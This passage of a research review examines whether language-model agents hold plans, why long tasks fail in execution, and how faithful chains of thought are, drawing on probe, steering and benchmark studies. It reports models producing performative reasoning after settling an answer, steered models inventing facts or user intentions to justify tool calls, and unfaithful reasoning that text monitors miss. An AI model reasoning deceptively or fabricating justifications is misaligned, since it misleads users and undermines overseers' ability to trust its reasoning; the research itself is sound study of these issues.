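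To check that the probes could find a signal, the researchers added a feature that contained the outcome, and the score rose to 1.0. With random noise or shuffled labels, it stayed near chance. On the real hidden states, the within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The result was statistically significant at only one combination of layer and turn for Qwen, with a score of 0.551, and at none for Laguna.

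The researchers also built a baseline from three measures of length: the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns. Across tasks, this baseline beat the best Laguna probe at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, it scored 0.50. The hidden states contained much information about the task, including the length of the run so far and the software project the task came from, but almost none that separated successful runs of the same task from failed ones.

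Early hidden states may still contain such information. The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a smaller effect. The probes were also trained on all tasks together, so they may have picked up the large differences between tasks and missed a weaker signal within them. Bulut tested for this in maths by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training. The probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached only 0.556 after 32.

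Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the agents' visible behaviour became more predictive of success as runs went on. In runs of at least ten turns by three Llama models, a predictor based on features such as error messages and repetition had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten.

In another dataset, with 17 models, failures were easier to predict for weaker agents. The score was 0.832 for the weakest model and slightly below 0.5 for the two strongest. The agents in *Doomed from the Start* were small, so some of that paper's early forecasts may reflect how individual runs were going. But its AUROCs pool different tasks, so they cannot show whether this is the case.

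### What remains when the task is fixed

Question difficulty explained much of the success of Kirin's probe across questions. On 1,164 new questions, simple facts about the question, together with token confidence, predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe's early signal was higher for the right one in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%).

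A text classifier reading the same 48 tokens scored 75%, and both it and the probe seem to rely on timing. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached a conclusion sooner. The probe was right in 76% of these pairs and in only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model was rushing to a wrong answer. Bulut found something similar in maths, where the early within-problem signal came mainly from three problems. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little or no reasoning.

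These early signals therefore seem to reflect the model's way of working. They don't reflect task difficulty or, as far as anyone has tested, the quality of a specific plan. The effect may also be limited to certain tasks and models. Kirin's probe favoured the right answer in only 53% of pairs on grade-school maths, and in 57% on the same logic questions in a closely related model. Both results are compatible with chance.

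The evidence is much stronger for finished answers. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a small network to rank solutions to the same problem using the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. The training compared only right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so the network could not benefit from learning which problems were harder. On grade-school maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its within-problem AUROC was 0.714 using one layer and 0.724 using four. A text-only network of similar size scored 0.519.

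That text network was trained from scratch, so its results show what a small network misses in the text, not that the text lacks the information. A pretrained text model with 7 billion parameters still outperformed Li and Zhu's network on the hardest problems.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores for programs written by diffusion models, which fill in and revise a partly masked text over several passes. For one model, the researchers also made small edits to code, such as changing "<" to "<=". The probe separated versions that passed from versions that failed with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks, so it was not just detecting messy style.

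The model's own confidence predicted success about as well as the probe did. On attempts by that model, the probe scored 0.842 and the best confidence measure 0.838, although only 19 tasks contributed to these scores. On a conventional model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. The probe scores are slightly inflated because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer on the same data used for the final score.

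| Study | What the probe reads | Within-task AUROC | Other predictors within task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | First 4 tokens of a maths solution | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Coding agent, turns 1 to 10 | 0.51 for both models | Length: 0.50 |
| Kirin | First 48 tokens of a logic answer | 0.74 | Text: 0.75 |
| Miglani and colleagues | Finished code, six diffusion models | 0.68 to 0.82 | Confidence: about equal where tested |
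| Li and Zhu | Finished grade-school maths solutions | 0.69 to 0.72 | Small text network: 0.52 |

A probe on a finished answer evaluates text the model has already written, so these scores do not show that a model represents a good plan in advance. Li and Zhu's results for models that reason at length support this distinction. Their network scored 0.884 when given hidden states from only a 4-billion-parameter model's final answer, but 0.672 when also given those from its reasoning. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the reasoning often reflect ideas that the model later abandons.

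Even for finished solutions, a high overall AUROC can hide a weak signal within individual tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that their probe tended to give wrong solutions higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, but each model had only 13 to 24 problems with both right and wrong solutions. For a reasoning model, the difference was reversed but not significant. Using the probe to pick the best of 12 solutions gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote.

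### General forecasts and specific plans

A success predictor and a plan detector measure different things. If the agent had planned to edit the correct file in all 20 Django runs, detecting that plan would not help predict success, but task difficulty would still predict the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.90. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's article task was close to this hypothetical case, with nearly as many planning features in wrong answers as in right ones.

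A correctness probe can also combine many weak cues, such as an unfamiliar topic, a long problem or a hurried start. These cues need not be part of a plan, and the model need not use the combination the probe finds. When Miglani and colleagues added random noise to a diffusion model's hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell while the share of programs that passed stayed fairly stable. Pushing the hidden states in the probe's "correct" direction did not improve the code.

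Difficulty and planning may still overlap. A task can be hard for a model because the model has no good plan for it, and a probe for difficulty would then partly measure plan quality. Comparisons across tasks cannot separate difficulty from plan quality, because tasks for which the model lacks a good plan will also differ from other tasks in many other ways.

A forecast can also miss failures in which a plan goes wrong during execution. Subhnil and colleagues took failed maths solutions and had the model continue from many points in each. Some solutions had a fatal step, after which almost no continuation reached the right answer, while others could still have been saved at every point tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe rated 81% of the solutions with a fatal step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of those that could have been saved.

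The researchers also trained probes to find the fatal step. No single probe did better than a rule that always guessed a point the same fraction of the way through the solution, which works fairly well because fatal steps usually come late. The labels may partly explain this result, since they came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point. Still, a probe that predicts failure well overall may not help much in finding where a plan went wrong.

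Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, come closer to linking specific content with success, although they study how a model represents a description, not what it plans. They gave models short texts describing, for example, which objects are to the left of or above others. Their probe reconstructs the layout from the hidden states, so they could measure how accurately the model represented each relation and then ask the model about that relation.

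The errors were adjusted within each layout so that harder layouts could not produce the result. More accurate representations were associated with higher scores for the right answer, and changing the hidden states along the probe's directions shifted the model's answers.

A similar study of plans would need many attempts at each task by the same model. The researchers would have to read the plan after the model had written some text, because the hidden states at the end of a shared prompt are the same in every attempt. They would decode a specific target, such as a rhyme word or the next function to write, and judge that target by the task's own standard before seeing the outcome. They would then test whether attempts with better plans succeed more often than other attempts at the same task, and whether knowing the plan improves predictions based on the text so far, the model's confidence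 and a general correctness probe.

If it does, the researchers could transfer the plan from a successful attempt into a failing one at the same task and check whether the finished output improves. Transferring a plan of equal quality would control for the disturbance that any patch causes. The study would also have to be large. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues started with 5,000 runs of Laguna but had only 142 usable tasks, just enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55.

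## Written plans and their execution

Agents often write out a plan before they act, so a researcher can read it, judge it and even swap in a better one. This makes it easier to find out why a run with a plan failed. The plan may have been bad, so that even perfect execution would not have completed the task. The agent may have abandoned a good plan by skipping steps or drifting into other work. Or it may have followed a good plan and made a mistake along the way. (Whether written reasoning reflects what really produced an answer is a separate question.)

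### How small errors add up

A correct plan can still fail in execution, because a long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy.

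Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H that a model can finish 50% of the time is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Two models with nearly equal single-step accuracy can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can finish.

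One experiment tested execution by itself by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan, because the words it received determined each step.

All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without written reasoning. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy, so it evidently got worse as it went on.

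Part of the decline came from the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also did worse when it had some. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

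The formula pᵗ therefore overestimates the success rate of a model whose mistakes lead to further mistakes. It can also underestimate success, because it doesn't account for errors that a model later corrects.

### Reasoning models on long puzzles

In 2025, researchers disputed whether failures on long puzzles come from planning or execution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models stop solving puzzles once the puzzles pass a certain size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle with eight disks (255 moves) 18.2% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks (511 moves).

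Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. The arithmetic supports this argument in this case. An 18.2% success rate over 255 moves corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, a model would solve nine disks only about 3% of the time, so the success rate can drop sharply without any sudden loss of ability.

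In a reply to critics, *The Illusion of Thinking* describes a test in which R1 always chose its most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse. This does not rule out execution errors, because a model's most probable next move can be wrong.

Shorter puzzles provide the stronger evidence that execution errors alone don't explain the failures. Models' accuracy also collapsed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Independent slips would push the success rate below 5% there only if accuracy were below about 76% per move. The models more likely lacked a workable plan for that puzzle.

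*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. In its preliminary tests, models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 were very accurate when asked only to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They could evidently state the plan in general form. However, the program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it does not show that a model could carry out the moves itself.

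*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempting the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes 127.

The task length at which models fail has also increased quickly. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5, a later model, 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step. Adding numbers is simpler than solving a puzzle, but the result shows that a collapse at a few hundred steps was not a fixed limit of reasoning models.

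### Models given a correct plan

If a bad plan is the main obstacle, supplying a good one should remove most failures. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SciTaRC*, tested this with 371 questions about tables in scientific papers. They wrote a plan for each question by hand, using instructions such as SELECT, COMPUTE and LOOP, with about ten instructions in an average plan. Four open models answered each question directly, with a plan they had written themselves, and with the hand-written plan:

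| Model | No plan | Own plan | Hand-written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% |

None of these four models scored above 49.1% with a correct plan, and the largest did no better with the plan than without it. GPT-5, which was not part of the plan experiment, answered 76.8% of the questions correctly without a plan, so the 49.1% maximum applies only to the four models.

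Wang and colleagues call a question a plan failure if the model got it wrong with its own plan but right with the correct, hand-written one, and an execution failure if it got it wrong with both. For Qwen2.5-Coder, about 12% of questions were plan failures and more than 65% were execution failures. These figures imply that the model got about 7% of questions right with its own plan but wrong with the correct one, so some apparent plan failures may be due to chance variation between runs. Execution failures also include cases where the model misread the correct plan or departed from it.

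A stronger model working without a plan failed more often by misunderstanding the task than by executing it badly. Wang and colleagues classified 98 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 by their first unrecoverable error. The model had misunderstood the question or the table in 73% of them and miscalculated in 17%. This count would miss any miscalculation that followed a misunderstanding.

St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, separated the causes of failure in more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a short plan for each of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, solved the problems with the plan in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 87.2%. Plans that LLaDA wrote for itself did not help, leaving accuracy at 74.9%. St Sauver then classified the 169 remaining failures by hand:

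| Reason for failure with Sonnet's plan | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan, wrong arithmetic | 100 | 59% |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 18% |
| Wrong plan | 27 | 16% |
| No answer | 11 | 7% |
| Plan ignored | 0 | 0% |

A detector that recognised a good plan would have wrongly predicted success in most of these cases. Plan quality still had a large effect on accuracy. When St Sauver supplied plans with a plausible but incorrect strategy, accuracy fell to 59.3%, far below its level with no plan.

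The model attended closely to bad plans as well as good ones, so attention to a plan is not a sign that the plan is good. At the start of generation, the tokens of Sonnet's plans received 1.8 times as much attention as an even spread would have given them. Plans with the wrong strategy also received more than an even share.

In St Sauver's experiment, changing the numbers in the plans removed the entire benefit of the plans. Accuracy was 86.9% with the unaltered plans and 74.5% with the altered ones, close to the level without a plan. St Sauver concludes that the model takes its strategy from the plan but does its own calculations. This conclusion understates the effect of the numbers.

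### Whether agents follow their plans

Agents work over many turns, so they have more chances to abandon a plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model explore and edit a software project. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with six variations of it, and with no plan.

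They used rules to label each action with its phase, and these labels agreed almost perfectly with those that two people independently gave to 320 actions. They then gave each run three scores, for the share of planned phases it included, their order, and the absence of other phases. Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch has skipped two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for the absence of other phases, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

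Runs that fixed the bug generally followed the standard plan more closely than runs that didn't. Difficulty could explain part of this, since a hard problem may both disrupt the plan and prevent a solution. On a harder benchmark, average compliance with the plan was 13% lower.

Liu and colleagues got better evidence by changing the plan while keeping the tasks the same. Success fell when they removed the standard plan, and it fell further when they replaced it with a poor one. Repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success. But adding sensible phases early on, such as running the project's existing tests first, sometimes made results worse. The compliance score measures only whether a phase took place, so an agent that validates its patch with a useless test gets the same score as one that tests it properly.

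In that experiment the researchers supplied the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write their own. Each agent first chose one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** follow a fixed plan without revising it.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step at a time and revise the rest.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals.
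- **Search:** try several candidate plans and select the best result.

The agent then wrote a plan and acted in a generic loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. The plan stayed in its prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its steps in order, even if it took other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept about 22% to 45% of their plans, except for Gemma-4-26B on software tasks, which kept 12%. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, agents kept 42% to 68%.

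Agents followed short plans more often than long ones. In the household simulation ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. The decline for DeepSeek-V4 is roughly what a constant 80% chance of following each step would produce, and the decline for the other two models is steeper.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as keeping a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and Oota and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the checker and each of the two people, and only 0.35 between the two people themselves.

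DeepSeek-V4 often succeeded without keeping its plan. It kept the plan in 27% of ALFWorld runs but completed the task in 48%, so it succeeded without keeping the plan in at least 21%. Keeping a plan did not guarantee success either. Gemma-4-26B kept its plan in 21.5% of runs but succeeded in only 15.3%, so it kept the plan and failed in at least 6%.

Oota and colleagues then replaced the generic loop with executors, programs that control the order of the agent's work and enforce a particular planning mode. This greatly improved success on ALFWorld:

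| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic loop, no plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Generic loop, plan in prompt | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Executor for the mode the agent chose | 72.1% | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Best single executor for all tasks | 91.8% (search) | 79.6% (search) | 60.0% (hierarchical) |

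The most striking improvement, from 48% to 92%, overstates the value of following a declared plan because it comes from using the search executor on every task, whatever mode the agent had chosen. That executor also runs several plans and keeps the result that a model judge rates highest. Extra attempts do not explain its whole advantage, because when Oota and colleagues gave the generic loop three attempts and the same judge, its success rate was still 12 to 38 percentage points lower.

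DeepSeek-V4 reached 72% success with the executor for the mode it had chosen. Some executors also let the agent revise its plan or delegate parts of the task, so this gain is not due to faithfulness alone. The predefined executor allows no revision, so it comes closest to testing the effect of simply following the plan. It raised success by 8 points for DeepSeek-V4, 1 point for Qwen3.6-35B and 36 points for Gemma-4-26B. Failure to follow the plan therefore seems to be a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others.

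With the sequential executor, DeepSeek-V4 completed all the steps of its plans but still failed 37% of the ALFWorld tasks. These failures must have come from bad plans or badly executed steps.

### Whether plans fade

An agent might abandon its plan because the plan loses influence as the conversation grows. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this in hidden states. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan early in each of 80 ALFWorld tasks and recorded its hidden states before every later action. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the exchange in which the model had written the plan. For each action, they calculated

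contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states with and without that exchange. The contrast is zero when the two point in the same direction. On average over 15 layers, it was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, a fourfold drop.

This doesn't show that the model forgot its plan. At the first action, the plan exchange is the most recent part of one history and is missing from the other. By the second action, both histories end with the same action and observation, which would make the hidden states more similar even if the missing exchange had been irrelevant. Mehta and Datta point out that the histories also differ in length, and that the model's replayed thoughts can restate parts of the plan. They did not run a control with unrelated text of the same length. In a small test of Qwen3-32B with written reasoning, the contrast grew over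 time instead of shrinking.

They also examined 31 runs in which another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that the agent had left its plan. On average, the contrast fell below 0.05 about four steps before the first deviation. The analysis included only runs that went off plan, so the contrast may fall just as early in runs that stay on plan. The result is therefore weak evidence that fading leads an agent to abandon its plan.

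Mehta and Datta repeatedly reinserted the plan while an agent worked on 30 ALFWorld tasks, which should help if fading causes failures. The number of solved tasks changed by at most one. They also removed most of the agent's history, and the success rate fell from 56.7% to 22.0% when only the instructions and the last four messages remained. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, so the agent needed its earlier observations and results more than the plan.

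Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that reminders helped coding agents. Their reminders repeated a standard workflow known to be useful, while Mehta and Datta's repeated whatever plan the agent had written. Software tasks also tend to be longer than household ones, so there may have been more mistakes for a reminder to prevent.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

Few of these studies can distinguish between a bad plan, an abandoned plan and poor execution, mainly because they differ in who judges the plan. Two other benchmarks, *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) and *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), assess written plans in other ways.

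| Study | Source of the judgement about the plan | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | The researchers supply the correct steps | Poor execution |
| Wang and colleagues | Experts write the correct plan | Bad plans, but not abandonment as distinct from poor execution |
| St Sauver | One researcher reads the failures | All three causes |
| Liu and colleagues | Standard software practice | Abandoned plans |
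| Oota and colleagues | Rules for step order, a model for quality | Abandoned plans, and bad plans less reliably |
| Pola and colleagues | A model scores plan and program | Bad plans and poor execution, less reliably |
| Chen and colleagues | Comparison with an expert-checked plan | Bad plans |

Chen and colleagues asked 14 models to plan disaster-response work by connecting specialised tools, such as flood predictors and image classifiers. They compared each plan with a reference plan and located its first error, which was most often a wrong tool or a wrong input. Accuracy dropped sharply for plans of more than two steps, so errors accumulate during planning as well as execution. The researchers never ran the plans and counted any departure from the reference as an error, so a different plan that would have worked was still marked wrong.

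Pola and colleagues had 14 open models write programs for five games with unusual programming languages. GPT-5.5 then scored each model's plan and program from 0 to 3. Plans scored higher than programs on average in every game, by 0.06 to 0.96 points, which suggests that the models often planned better than they programmed.

But the judge was also given the results of running the program, so its score for the plan may depend on whether the program worked. Solved tasks automatically received 3 for both plan and program, which makes the gap between the two scores small wherever models succeed often. The largest gap was in a game that no model solved. The average plan there scored 1.44, and the scoring guide describes a plan scoring 1 as missing the core of the solution. So many of these cases were mediocre plans followed by worse programs, not good plans badly executed.

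Oota and colleagues also used a model, Gemma-4-26B, to score plans on ALFWorld from 0 to 3. The scores barely predicted success across tasks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. These weak correlations are poor evidence that plan quality matters little once an agent starts to act. Many of the average scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate with success, and the model's scores may not reflect which plans work in that environment. St Sauver's plans with a wrong strategy did lower accuracy, by 16 points.

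## Chain of thought, early decisions and correct answers

A model may settle on an answer well before its chain of thought reveals it, in which case an observer could read the answer from the model's hidden states sooner than from the text. The chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. It is less faithful if it omits something that influenced the answer, or if it appears to weigh options after the model has settled on one. An answer detected early may still be wrong, and faithful reasoning does not necessarily lead to correct answers more often.

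### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. Questions from the MMLU benchmark mostly test recall, while those from GPQA-Diamond are graduate-level science problems that take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

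- **Probe:** a classifier reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. (An ordinary probe on a single token did little better than chance.)
- **Forced answer:** the researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately.
- **Text monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it points to, or replies that there isn't one yet.

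They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer already matches the final answer but the monitor can't find it in the text. To measure this, they calculated how fast each method's accuracy rises as the reasoning goes on, and averaged the difference in slope between the probe (or forced answer) and the monitor:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
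|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe predicts R1's answer well from the start, so its accuracy has little room to rise, while the monitor's accuracy climbs as the text reveals the answer. Their slopes differ by 0.417. On GPQA, all three methods start near chance and improve at about the same pace, so the difference is 0.012. These figures compare how fast accuracy rises, so a constant gap between probe and monitor would also score zero. They don't measure the share of the reasoning that is performative.

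The monitor's instructions discouraged it from solving the question itself, so the gap reflects when an answer appears in the text, not when a knowledgeable reader could guess it. On an easy recall question, such a reader might not need any of the reasoning.

One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in R1's answer was above 90% before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On another question, about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. After R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

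Expressions of doubt are some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest. R1 therefore expressed doubt less often when the probe was consistently confident, but it still expressed some.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on about half of the multiple-choice questions. Stopping the reasoning early saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced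 accuracy by 2%.

A forced answer is the answer a model would give if interrupted, which is not quite the same as a decision. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer briefly changed and then reverted about three times per chain of thought.

### Tool choices before the reasoning starts

Some decisions can be predicted from a model's hidden states before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks, along with descriptions of software tools, and recorded whether the models called a tool. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

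The prompt may explain much of this accuracy. One benchmark, When2Call, includes requests with no tools. For the other, BFCL, the researchers combined requests that the tools could fulfil with requests that they could not. A probe could do well by recognising these situations. The researchers did not test how well the text of the prompt predicts the choice.

They also tested whether the probed information affects the choice. They steered the models with the difference between the average hidden states before tool calls and before responses without one. They put the share of decisions that flipped at 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting for each, with 100 examples per direction, the rates were:

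| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the tool direction does influence the choice. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with the tool direction both while the models read the prompt and throughout their writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the reasoning determined the decision. To show that, they would have had to steer only at that point.

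The steered models often wrote reasons for their new choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it again noted that the request was about playing music, but it treated the volume function as a play command and set the volume to 100. Two language models judged such cases and agreed on 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it.

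### The final answer or the next option

Han, Kim and Jeon argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) that a probe which seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next few words the model will write. A model that weighs several options has to name them, and just before it names one, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. If that option is also the final answer, the probe will appear to have found a decision.

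To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the next option mentioned and another to predict the final answer. Both read the hidden state just before the model named a wrong option, at a point where it had not yet named its final answer. On synthetic logic puzzles, the results were:

| Model | Next option (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
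| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final-answer probe was sensitive enough to detect a weak artificial signal. When the researchers added a signal for the final answer to Qwen's hidden states, the probe's accuracy rose to 32% even at a tenth of full strength. The probe could still have missed an answer that the model encodes in another way.

These models were not in reasoning mode and wrote explanations only because the prompt asked for them, so the researchers repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using MMLU questions. It seemed to show the same pattern, with 79% accuracy for the next option and 30% for the final answer. But a control failed, because accuracy was 43% after they shuffled the next-option labels, when it should have dropped to about a third. They attribute this to models discussing options in order, which makes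 the next one partly predictable. They do not count this result as evidence that the pattern extends to reasoning models.

They found the opposite in another reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, this time using a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, which reads all the tokens so far. The probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 points for the next option. Before the model had referred to any option, the gain for the final answer was already 40 points.

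The objection therefore doesn't account for every early reading, and it has little bearing on forced answers, which involve no probe. It remains serious for probes that read a hidden state just before a model names an option. Han, Kim and Jeon say they can't explain why the results differ, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed at once. They tried to separate these factors, but the next-option probes did not train reliably on the puzzles. They also warn that even when a probe reads the final answer well, this does not establish when the model commits to it.

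### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers can't compare a chain of thought with a complete record of the model's computation, so they test faithfulness through its effects. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law. They ran each problem normally and then again with a flawed argument inserted at the start of the model's own reasoning. They score faithfulness as

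F = C₁ × C₂ × K,

where each term is 0 or 1. C₁ is 1 if the reasoning, explanation and answer in the normal output agree, or if the text explains any change of position. C₂ applies the same test to the output with the flawed argument. K is 1 if the flawed argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. OpenAI's o3 judged what each part of an output supported, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

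By this measure, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B scored highest, with 73% of its outputs faithful, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 28%. Average scores were lowest for code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%).

The definition excludes some behaviour that most people would call faithful. If a model points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, K is 0 and the output counts as unfaithful, however accurately the text describes what happened. Lack of influence accounted for 75% of Magistral-Small's failures, and in some of those the model may have rightly rejected a bad argument.

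### Faithful reasoning and correct answers

A model can faithfully follow its stated reasoning to a wrong answer. One maths problem was to count the abelian groups with 16 elements (number systems in which the order of addition doesn't matter) that satisfy x + x + x + x = 0 for every element x. Three of the five possible groups do. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was given a planted argument that wrongly excludes a group in which x + x is already 0, although adding two more copies of x still gives 0. The model continued from this argument, repeated the mistake in its explanation and answered 2.

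Conversely, the model sometimes gives the right answer after text that supports a wrong one, without explaining the change. Han, Lee and Do call this a silent correction.

They compared average accuracy with average faithfulness for each combination of model and area. After they removed overall differences between models and between areas, the correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). This shows no clear link, but the interval doesn't rule out a moderate one. Every planted argument leads to a wrong answer, so the design also biases the result against a positive link. The comparison uses averages, so it can't show whether faithful answers to a given question are right more often than unfaithful ones.

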